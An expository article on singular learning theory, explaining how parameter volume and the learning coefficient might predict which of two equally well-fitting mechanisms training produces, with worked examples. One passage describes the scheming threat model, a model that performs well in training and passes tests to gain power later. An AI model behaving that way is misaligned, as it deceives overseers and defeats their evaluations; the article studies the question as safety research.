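# Ranking neural network mechanisms by parameter volume and learning coefficient

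## What is being compared when two mechanisms fit the training data equally well?

Two neural networks can fit the same training data equally well but work differently inside. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, suggests comparing such solutions by how much volume each takes up in the space of possible parameter settings, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. Some AI safety researchers hope these measurements could help predict which solution training will produce.

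A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Toy models have a few thousand, and the largest language models have a trillion or more. Every possible setting of the parameters is a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each parameter.

The training loss scores a point in weight space against the training data. For a network that outputs probabilities the usual score is

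L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where w is the setting, n is the number of examples, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) is the probability that the network gives to the right answer yᵢ on input xᵢ. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105. At 0.99 the loss is about 0.010. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. It starts at a random point, computes which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, makes the change and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

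Bayesian statistics describes learning with no path through weight space at all. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weight space that ignores the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, suggest an independent bell curve for each weight, by analogy with the random numbers from which real training runs start. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior density φ(w) of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the data. That probability is e^(−n·L_n(w)), so the resulting distribution, the posterior, satisfies

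posterior density of w ∝ φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)).

The posterior probability of a patch of weight space is the integral of this expression over the patch, divided by its integral over the whole space. If the loss has the same constant value in two patches, the exponential factor is identical in both and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If the prior gave one patch three millionths of the total and the other one millionth, the odds remain three to one after a thousand examples or a billion. The basic reason to study volume is that the data can shift the odds between two patches only if their losses differ.

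Real losses vary over a patch, and most of the mathematics deals with that variation. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian updating. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state that the settings SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) rely on a correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian updating, which they call "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

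### Counting brackets or checking nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules could produce the labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string (()()) is true under both rules and ((() is false under both, but ))(( is true only under the counting rule.

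Li and colleagues left strings of that last kind out of training. Half of their million training strings satisfied both rules and half violated both, so a network could label every one correctly using either rule. They then tested the networks on a separate set of a thousand strings like ))(( to see which rule each had learned, and most networks followed one rule or the other.

When the training data do not single out one solution, the problem is called underspecification. Solutions that make no errors can still differ in loss. The networks at 0.9 and 0.99 both label everything correctly, but their losses differ tenfold. Wang and Murfet, who reuse the bracket task, treat both rules as reaching zero loss, but a classifier of this type only approaches zero loss as its weights grow without limit. Exactly equal loss is therefore an idealisation, and because the posterior multiplies the loss by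 n, a tiny gap can matter a good deal when there is enough data.

### Function, mechanism and program

It is common to hear that training favours simple solutions. The claim changes its meaning depending on what is supposed to be simple.

A function is defined only by the output it gives for each input. Counting and nesting give the same output for every training string but different outputs for ))((, so they are different functions.

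A mechanism is the internal algorithm a network uses to turn input into output, and different mechanisms can compute the same function. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two mechanisms that networks learn for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 plus 3 makes 1. Both give the right sums, and both represent each number as a point on a circle. The Clock mechanism adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplication. The Pizza mechanism averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, for which absolute values are enough.

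The Clock and the idealised Pizza algorithm compute the same function only in the sense that their final answers agree. In Pizza, the score for the correct answer has an extra factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. The two algorithms therefore differ in their confidence, and the loss depends on confidence.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that the posterior can distinguish two mechanisms that agree in everything, including confidence, though in a setting far from ordinary neural networks. The paper studies Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, with random errors in reading the machine's code. The probabilities of those errors form a continuous space that serves as the weight space. Two algorithms with identical outputs can have differently shaped regions around them in this space, because errors in one may do less damage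 than errors in the other, and the posterior depends on the surrounding region as well as the point itself. Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that the same is true of neural networks.

A program is code that would do the same job as the mechanism, and shorter code counts as simpler. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity", the length of the shortest version of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. The counting rule needs a running total and one check at the end. Nesting needs the same total and a check at every step, so its code is slightly longer. How much longer depends on the programming language. Discussions of algorithmic complexity often ignore such differences between languages, but Carlsmith is not sure that this is safe.

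Carlsmith prefers "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm, and warns against "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". The warning applies to volume because a region's volume is a prior probability. Calling a mechanism simple because its region is large doesn't explain why the region is large.

The learning coefficient λ, the second of the two proposed measures, is closer to parameter simplicity. In statistical models without redundant parameters it equals half the number of parameters, and Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, describe it as an effective parameter count. People in the field also compare it to program length, as Hoogland (2025) did in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Troiani and Murfet give this comparison limited support with a theorem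 about the Solomonoff distribution, which assigns a string of data a probability M by summing 2^(−length) over all the programs that output it. They prove that −ln M is at most n·L + λ·ln n, where L is the loss of the best setting, up to smaller terms and a constant that covers the description of the model. So λ limits how fast the length of the encoded data can grow with n. This is only an upper bound, and it applies to the model as a whole, so it does not imply that, of two mechanisms in one network, the one with the shorter program has the lower λ.

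The bracket networks are another reason to keep program length separate. Li and colleagues report that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and one- and three-layer networks towards counting. But the length of a Python program does not change with network depth.

### Where a region begins and ends

To compare mechanisms by volume, we assign each one a region of weight space, consisting of the weight settings that implement it at near-minimal loss. The mechanism's parameter volume V(ε) is the prior probability of the settings in its region whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

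Wang and Murfet write about the counting and nesting solutions as if each were a single point, but acknowledge in a footnote that they mean "regions of parameter space". This shortcut is reasonable, but defining each region requires some choices that the mathematics does not determine.

Many different weight settings can produce the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. A hidden layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), so ten neurons have 3,628,800. Networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, also have one continuous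 freedom per hidden neuron. For example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. Smoother neurons such as sigmoid or tanh units lack this freedom but still allow the swaps.

The region can include every copy of a mechanism made by reordering neurons, or just one. If the prior treats all neurons alike, including every copy multiplies the volume by the number of copies but doesn't change the learning coefficient λ, because each copy's volume shrinks at the same rate. Two mechanisms in the same architecture will often have the same number of copies, so the multiplier cancels when their volumes are compared. But a mechanism that uses several interchangeable neurons has fewer distinct copies, so the multiplier can differ.

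The boundary between mechanisms is also not always sharp. Zhong and colleagues distinguish Clock from Pizza partly with a score between 0 and 1 that measures how little the network's confidence depends on the distance between the inputs. Their two showcase networks are clearly different, scoring 0.85 and 0.17. But the typical ranges for the two algorithms meet at 0.4, and a network at 0.39 is hardly different in kind from one at 0.41. They also found networks that run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, each compensating for the others' errors. In the bracket task, a few one-layer networks fitted neither rule. They classified unseen strings by the first bracket alone, but did not use this shortcut on strings they had seen.

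The level of description seems the most awkward of these choices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents Clock and Pizza networks as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the networks all compute one geometric map and differ only in the intermediate steps. On that view, the Clock and Pizza regions are a single region. The nesting region, however, might split. Li and colleagues found that networks that follow the nesting rule can differ in their attention heads, the components that select which positions in the string to draw on. Some heads attend mostly to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, while others attend to different positions depending on how the string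 ends.

How broadly a mechanism is described affects its ranking. When two separate regions are merged, their volumes add and the merged region takes the lower of their two λ values, so a broad label never ranks below its own parts. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" starts with far more probability than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but nobody would take this as evidence about the man. A fair comparison has to describe both mechanisms in the same amount of detail. This is fairly easy for counting and nesting, because their behaviour on strings like ))(( separates them. It will be harder for anything as loosely defined as a goal.

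### Ranking at equal loss

Suppose two regions reach the same training loss and we accept the boundary drawn between them. To predict that training will produce the mechanism in the region with the larger V(ε), or the lower λ, we need estimates of these quantities that are accurate enough to rank the regions. Training must also favor the higher-ranked region.

This question matters particularly to people who worry about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A model with the goal its developers intended would also perform well, so the training data may separate the two no better than Li's million strings separated counting from nesting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a version of the same worry in which a simple but misaligned solution competes with a complex but aligned one. A single string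 such as ))(( is enough to distinguish counting from nesting, but a schemer, on Carlsmith's account, would recognise many of the tests meant to expose it and behave well on those too. If neither the training data nor later testing distinguishes the two models, something else determines which one training produces. One candidate is the share of weight space that each occupies.

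## How do parameter volume and the learning coefficient measure a region of weight space?

The rule that V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ is a simplified form of a law from Watanabe's theory. For small ε,

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is a positive rational number. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases, and values above 1 add a slowly growing logarithm. The constant c covers everything else: how far the region extends, how steeply the loss rises at its sides, and how much prior probability lies nearby.

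In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, from a property of a whole model to a property of the neighbourhood of a single solution. They also interpreted it in bits. Specifying a set of parameter settings with probability V takes −log₂ V bits, so λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

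The loss in this law is the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, rather than the training loss on n examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states that the law holds for any non-negative analytic function on a bounded weight space. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near every point. Networks of tanh neurons give analytic outputs, but a ReLU neuron has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not directly cover ReLU networks. Lau and colleagues note that the theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that mathematicians can relax most of them case by case.

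### Working out λ by hand

In the examples below, the parameters u and v each lie between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior on the square. Every loss has a minimum of zero, so V(ε) is the fraction of the square where the loss is at most ε.

The loss u² + v² is a bowl. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε, whose share of the square is πε/4, so λ = 1. In d dimensions the disc becomes an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. Statisticians call such a minimum regular. Every regular minimum of a d-parameter model has the same λ, and its curvature affects only c.

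The loss (u + v)² is zero all along the line u = −v. This is the simplest case of degeneracy, which means that parameters can change in some directions with little or no change in loss. The low-loss settings form a strip around the line, with a share of √ε − ε/4, so λ = 1/2. Daniel Murfet says in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that λ in such cases is half the number of squares in the loss. For example, if a loss has ten parameters but is a sum of eight squares, λ is 4.

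The rule doesn't apply when the loss is u⁴. Here v is free and u is only weakly constrained. The loss stays within ε for any u up to ε^(1/4) in size, so λ = 1/4. The curvature at the minimum is zero in both directions, so a method that used only curvature would wrongly treat u as completely free.

The loss u²v² is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. The region where |uv| ≤ √ε covers the same share of each quarter of the square, so it is enough to calculate its area in the quarter where u and v are positive. If u is below √ε, any v is allowed, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger u, v can be at most √ε/u, and integrating this from √ε to 1 contributes √ε · ½ ln(1/ε). The total share is √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for a single valley, but the crossing adds a logarithmic factor.

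| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.0000008 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.008 |
| u⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.03 |

The general way to find λ and m is to change coordinates until the loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change stretches or squeezes volume, which multiplies the volume element by further powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on. λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss u²v² already has this form, and both coordinates give 1/2. For u²v⁴ they give 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For the bowl, substituting v = ut turns the loss into u²(1 + t²) and the area element into |u| du dt, so h = 1, k = 1 and λ = 1, as before.

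Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that finding them is feasible only for small models. For larger networks, researchers therefore estimate λ by sampling.

### From volume to posterior odds

The free energy of a region converts its volume and loss into a posterior probability. It is

F = −ln ∫ φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)) dw,

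with the integral taken over the region. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so a low free energy means a high probability.

We can work out F directly if we ignore the difference between training loss and population loss, and take V(ε) = c·ε^λ exactly. Let L be the region's minimum loss. The settings whose loss exceeds L by between ε and ε + dε have prior probability c·λ·ε^(λ−1) dε, and the data multiply the weight of each by e^(−n(L+ε)). Adding up over all ε gives

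F = n·L + λ·ln n − ln c − ln Γ(λ+1),

where Γ(λ+1) is the factorial of λ, extended to fractions. Watanabe proved that the leading terms survive when the training loss fluctuates randomly around the population loss. The general expansion is

F = n·L + λ·ln n − (m−1)·ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where L is now the training loss at the region's best setting. Levine explains the λ·ln n term for a regular minimum. With n examples the posterior concentrates in a ball with a radius of about 1/√n. The ball's prior volume is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2)·ln n, so each parameter costs half of ln n.

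To compare regions A and B, subtract their free energies and keep the two largest terms:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n·ΔL + Δλ·ln n,

where ΔL = L_B − L_A and Δλ = λ_B − λ_A. A positive result favours A. At equal loss the odds grow like n^Δλ, so if A's coefficient is lower by 2, ten times as much data multiplies the odds in A's favour by 100.

The formula omits three terms. The first, (m_A − m_B)·ln ln n, is usually small, since ln ln n is only 2.6 at a million examples. The second, the constant ln(c_A/c_B) + ln Γ(λ_A+1) − ln Γ(λ_B+1), can be very large. The third is random and depends on which examples are in the training set.

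Chance also affects ΔL. Suppose two regions have the same population loss but give different probabilities to individual examples, as Clock and Pizza networks would because they differ in confidence. Their training losses will then differ by chance. If the gap on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of one in λ contributes only ln n, or 9.2, so chance could outweigh it. Watanabe's conditions rule this out by requiring all the best settings to make the same predictions. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data.

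### Why volume and λ can disagree

The volume law describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, but with n training examples the relevant tolerance is about 1/n. If a setting's loss is ε above the minimum, its posterior weight is multiplied by e^(−nε). This factor is 37% at ε = 1/n and 0.005% at ε = 10/n, so settings with ε far above 1/n contribute little to the posterior unless there are a great many of them.

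In a region with a high λ, the number of available settings rises steeply with ε, and in the direct calculation above the average excess loss under the posterior is λ/n. "About 1/n" is therefore right about how the tolerance scales with data, but it leaves out the factor λ, which can be large. According to Levine, λ/n is also the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data, to leading order, when the model can represent the truth exactly.

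Urdshals and colleagues get the 1/n scale from data compression, by asking how finely a sender should specify a model before using it to encode n examples. Even the best-fitting model has an error of about 1/n, so a finer grid would use more bits to separate models that are indistinguishable on the examples, without any benefit.

Because n is finite, the ranking by λ and the ranking by volume can differ. Suppose two regions have equal minimum loss and volumes

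V_A = 10⁻⁶ · ε¹⁰ and V_B = ε¹².

A has a learning coefficient λ of 10 and B has one of 12, so ranking by lowest λ always puts A first. Ranking by volume depends on the tolerance ε. The volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻³, but B's is 100 times larger at ε = 10⁻², and A's is 100 times larger at ε = 10⁻⁴.

The region with the higher posterior probability also changes as the training set grows. At 1,000 examples, the two-term formula favours A by a million to one, but including the constants favours B by 132 to one. The regions are equally probable at about 11,500 examples, where λ/n is close to 10⁻³ for both, and at 100,000 examples A is favoured by 76 to one. Someone who knew both coefficients exactly, but not the constants, would therefore pick the wrong region for any training set smaller than about 11,500 examples.

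The exponent λ can also mislead. If the loss is u⁴ + 10⁻⁸·u², then λ is 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates near zero. It dominates only when |u| is below 10⁻⁴, where the loss is below roughly 10⁻¹⁶. At larger tolerances the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4, and it would take about 10¹⁶ examples for the true value to matter.

Murfet gives a similar warning in the AXRP interview. The theory predicts how the posterior moves between regions as data accumulate, but nobody knows all the lower-order terms, and they could prevent the predicted shifts even in toy systems. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues for relying less on the large-data limit and more on quantities borrowed from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity. Heat capacity corresponds to a learning coefficient measured at a finite amount of data. This approach seems better for ranking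 two regions, because the ranking depends on their volumes at the tolerance set by the data. λ is a good substitute for volume only when the constants are similar or n is very large.

### Rescaling and the choice of coordinates

λ does have an advantage over volume, which comes out in an older argument about flat minima. Researchers had proposed that trained networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide area. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most definitions of flatness give different answers for networks that compute the same function.

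Two settings of the weights can give the same network behavior but differ in sharpness. Consider a single ReLU neuron with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, both positive, trained to reproduce positive inputs. Its output is uv times the input, so the loss is proportional to (uv − 1)², and every point on the curve uv = 1 is a perfect solution. A common measure of sharpness adds up the curvatures of the loss along the coordinate axes. For (uv − 1)², the sum is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the network behaves identically at both points. The sum grows without limit further along the curve.

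Ordinary volume has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected set of parameter settings around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's has infinite volume. The proof starts with a small box inside this set. Rescaling the two layers in opposite directions moves the box without changing the loss, and either the box can grow without limit or infinitely many separate copies of it fit inside the set. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat by this measure, so volume cannot rank them.

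Measuring volume by prior probability keeps it finite, since a probability cannot exceed one. Because the whole region is counted, it doesn't matter which of the equivalent points training reached. But Dinh and colleagues also objected that the coordinates are arbitrary. One can stretch weight space around one minimum and squeeze it around another without changing which functions are available. Each region keeps its prior probability if the prior is stretched along with the space, but the probabilities change if someone instead puts a new bell curve on the new coordinates.

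λ escapes both objections. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near a given point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that lies between two fixed positive numbers. V(ε) can therefore grow or shrink by a bounded factor, which alters c, but the power of ε stays the same. In the one-neuron example λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve. The choice of prior doesn't affect λ either, provided the prior density is smooth and positive at the minimum.

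Volume depends even on the width of the prior. Suppose region B fixes 24 weights, while region A fixes 20 and leaves the other four free. Their coefficients are 12 and 10, as in the crossover example. Doubling the width of a bell-curve prior roughly halves the density at each fixed weight, if those weights are near the centre. B's volume then falls by a factor of about 2²⁴ and A's by about 2²⁰, so the ratio of A's volume to B's grows by a factor of about 16. This would move the crossover in that example from ε = 0.001 to 0.004, so a ranking by volume needs a stated prior.

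Others have tried to repair flatness measures. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures sharpness relative to how much a change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities, and argues that the result no longer depends on rescaling. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) addresses a different redundancy: adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's final weight matrix leaves all its class probabilities unchanged but can change a flatness score. Such repairs address the choice of coordinates but not the problem with u⁴, where the second derivative at the minimum is zero and can't be used to determine how fast the volume shrinks.

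### λ and description length

Troiani and Murfet prove a bound for the Solomonoff distribution M by constructing a program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The bound has the same leading terms as the free energy, n·L + λ·ln n.

The program starts with the whole of weight space and repeatedly splits it into smaller cells, choosing one at random each time in proportion to its prior probability. Before writing the t-th data item, it shrinks the current cell until using the centre to represent the whole cell changes the item's log-probability by at most 1/t². It then samples the item from the model at that centre. The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, however long the data. The program's probability of producing the data is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's, and the free energy expansion also applies to the program. The proof requires the model to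 be computable and every outcome's probability to stay above a fixed positive number.

The program's length includes the bits used to choose cells at random. A cell with more prior probability takes fewer bits to choose, which is how volume enters the bound. With λ = 10 and a million examples, the term λ·ln n is about 138 nats, or 199 bits.

The argument cannot rank two mechanisms by program length, because applying it to two regions separately gives only two upper limits on the same number M. A related theorem by Urdshals and colleagues about two-part codes inspired the construction. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses similar connections to bound a Bayesian learner's prediction error on data unlike its training data.

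Lau and colleagues give an example in which λ and program length rank two functions in opposite orders. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and its output is w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x). The function f₁ is simple, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table that only a long program could reproduce. If the data come from f₁, the best setting is w = 1, where the loss is approximately quadratic and λ = 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the best setting is w = 0, where the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower coefficient because the designer placed it at w = 0, where w⁸ is flat. Using s = w⁸ as the parameter would give both functions a coefficient of 1/2. The invariance of λ doesn't apply to this change of parameter, because the map from w to s has no smooth inverse at zero.

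Lau and colleagues concede that the example is contrived. The weights of a real network define its algorithm, more like source code, instead of blending two ready-made functions, so λ might track program length better there. Lau and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

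## Why do some mechanisms occupy more of weight space than others?

A mechanism fills a large part of weight space when many settings of the weights implement it. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with 16 possible values, and every setting of the weights has the same prior probability. A mechanism that needs 20 weights to have particular values, and works whatever the other 80 are, has 16⁸⁰ settings. One that needs 30 weights to have particular values has 16⁷⁰. The first therefore has 16¹⁰, or about 10¹², times as many settings as the second, and its prior probability is higher by the same factor.

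If the weights are continuous and the loss is a sum of squares, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of squares. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives this as ½(N − N_free), where N_free is the number of directions in which the N weights can move without changing the loss. The two mechanisms then have learning coefficients of 10 and 15.

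### Unused units and copies

The example assumes that 80 of the weights have no effect, but in a neural network, something has to prevent them from having one.

Suppose a layer has 100 hidden units, each with five incoming weights and one outgoing weight, for a total of 600 weights. Each weight can take 16 values, including zero. A mechanism that uses three of the units has to keep the other 97 from affecting the output. Setting their outgoing weights to zero does this while fixing the fewest weights, because their incoming weights can then take any value. The three-unit mechanism therefore fixes 18 weights on its own units and 97 on the others, or 115 in total. A five-unit mechanism fixes 30 and 95, or 125 in total. The difference is again ten weights, so the three-unit mechanism again occupies 16¹⁰ times as much of weight space.

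The five-unit mechanism makes up some of this difference because it can be placed in the layer in more ways. Three units can be placed in 100 × 99 × 98 ways, and five units in 97 × 96 = 9,312 times as many. That factor is an upper limit because it assumes every unit does a different job. If the units within each mechanism are interchangeable, the factor is only 466. Even with the full 9,312, the three-unit mechanism still has more than 100 million times as many settings.

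Copies can increase a mechanism's volume if units have very few incoming weights. With one incoming weight each, two extra units divide the volume by 16² = 256 but also multiply it by 9,312, so the net effect is an increase. Units in large models have thousands of incoming weights, so copies should matter much less in those models.

With continuous weights, spare units constrain the weights less than this count suggests, because their outputs can cancel. Suppose a network has one input x, one output and a layer of tanh units without biases. A spare unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a adds a·tanh(bx) to the output, which is about abx − ab³x³/3 for small b. The spare units barely change the output if the sums of ab, ab³ and so on over all of them are close to zero. These few conditions apply to the group as a whole, and the later ones hold almost automatically when b is small.

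Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this into an upper bound on λ. In the one-input, one-output case, the bound depends on the powers in the expansion of tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The spare units add to 2λ the number of these powers that can be summed, smallest first, before the total exceeds the number of incoming weights, one per spare unit. If the last power only partly fits, it counts as a fraction. For a hundred spare units, the first ten powers sum to 100, so the units add 10 to the bound on 2λ, or 5 to the bound on λ. If each unit needed its own outgoing weight fixed at zero, they would add 50 to λ.

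For a target function that needs three of 100 such units, the rule gives λ = 7.92, and for one that needs five it gives 9.87. The units in use contribute 3 and 5, while silencing the spare ones adds 4.92 and 4.87. The difference in λ therefore comes almost entirely from the units in use. Kurumadani's bound matches the known exact values for a single input but can be too high for more inputs.

### Constraints that overlap

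Few trained networks divide neatly into used and unused units. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) instead counts the constraints that training examples place on the weights. If the network has a single output, keeping that output fixed on one example puts one constraint on the weights. With k examples and N weights, the weights can normally still move in N − k directions, or more if some constraints are redundant.

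To test whether k examples impose k separate constraints on the weights, Hebbar takes the gradient of the output on each example, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. If these gradients are linearly dependent, there are fewer than k separate constraints. A network can produce this dependence by discarding information. When two examples have identical activations at some layer, the output responds identically on both to all later weights.

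Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, and that after the first 30 weights the examples fall into ten groups with identical activations. Within a group, the gradients can differ only in their first 30 entries. All 100 gradients therefore span at most 10 + 30 = 40 dimensions, which leaves at least 960 free directions instead of at least 900. If the examples merged into these groups only after 80 weights, the minimum would be 910, so discarding information earlier guarantees more free directions. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that is off passes no gradient back to the weights before it.

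On this account, the counting rule for brackets might occupy a larger region of weight space than the nesting rule. Counting needs only a running total, so a counting network can treat as equivalent some strings that a nesting network must distinguish. But this is a guess, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the favoured rule changed with network depth.

Discarding information leads to dependent gradients, but a commenter on Hebbar's post pointed out that they can have other causes. Also, 960 is only an upper limit, because moving the weights further along a direction with no first-order effect can still change the output.

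Bushnaq and colleagues work out how many free directions particular structures create. Suppose two units always have the same activation on the training data. Any unit in the next layer can then have its weight on one raised and its weight on the other lowered by the same amount without changing its input. If the next layer has 50 units, this gives 50 free directions and lowers λ by 25. The same is true of any other exact linear relation, for example if one unit always equals the sum of two others.

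Weight matrices of low rank create linear relations among activations. If a matrix of rank three feeds ten linear units, their activations are all combinations of three numbers, so there are seven relations among them. Kurumadani counts the directions with non-zero curvature for a linear network with ten units in each of its input, hidden and output layers, at a setting where the spare weights are zero. There are 19 such directions if the network computes a map of rank one and 75 if the rank is five, out of 200 weights. Some of the remaining weights still affect the loss through higher powers.

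Dependence can also occur on the output side. If the output always responds to two units in the same proportion, changing the input to one can offset a change in the input to the other. Each unit in the previous layer provides one such direction in weight space. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these directions are flat only to second order, whereas those from dependent activations are completely flat.

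ReLU units in one layer have more freedom if they are synchronised, meaning that they switch on and off for exactly the same training examples. Together they act as a linear map, so the incoming weights can mix the units and the outgoing weights can undo the mixing. Ten synchronised units have up to 10² = 100 free directions, while ten units that fire on different examples have only ten, which come from rescaling each unit. If the whole layer is synchronised, its two weight matrices act as one, and the layer adds nothing to the effective number of parameters. An attention head's value and output matrices behave similarly because only their product matters, which gives a head of dimension 64 64² = 4,096 free directions. If two heads in a layer attend to the same positions, these weights can also be mixed between the heads, which adds another 8,192 free directions.

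Two weights that can each vary without raising the loss cannot always vary together. In the loss u²v², either weight can move alone while the other is zero, but moving both raises the loss, so the pair contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ. If u and v belonged to separate modules that did not interact, both could move at once and the pair would contribute zero. This fits a heuristic argument by Bushnaq and colleagues that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate.

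Exact relations are rare in real networks, so whether a weight is free depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose the activations in a layer vary along some direction by only about 0.01. Changing a weight on that direction by 1 then raises the squared error by about 0.0001. The weight is free at a tolerance of 0.001 but not at 0.000001. The number of independent features affects λ, and their size affects the constant c. An earlier post, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022), discusses both quantities. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring λ at a chosen tolerance, but describe how to choose it as an open problem.

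### Random networks and narrow teachers

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, used a count like the one for the 100 units to prove a theorem about generalisation. A small teacher network sorts inputs into two classes. The weights of a wider student network of the same depth are drawn at random from Q equally likely values that include zero, and are redrawn until the student classifies all the training examples as the teacher does. The theorem requires an activation function that gives zero for an input of zero.

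Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the teacher's function. The theorem says that with more than

[−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

training examples, the student's error rate on new data is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here ε is an error rate, not a tolerance on the loss.) The student needs about 1/p draws before it hits on the teacher's function, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that someone wrote down before seeing the data. A bad function on a short list is unlikely to pass many tests by luck.

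In the layer of 100 units, a three-unit teacher fixes 115 weights, so −ln p is at most 115 × ln 16, or about 319. About 3,300 examples are then enough for an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard bound based on all 600 weights would require about 16,700 examples.

Deeper networks need more blocking, because each unused unit must have a zero weight into every unit that the teacher uses in the next layer. If the student has 1,000 units in each of two successive layers and the teacher has ten, matching the teacher fixes about 10,000 weights between those layers. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an extra scaling weight reduces this to about 2,100, since a single zero can then switch off a whole unit. This small change in architecture gives the same function a much larger share of weight space.

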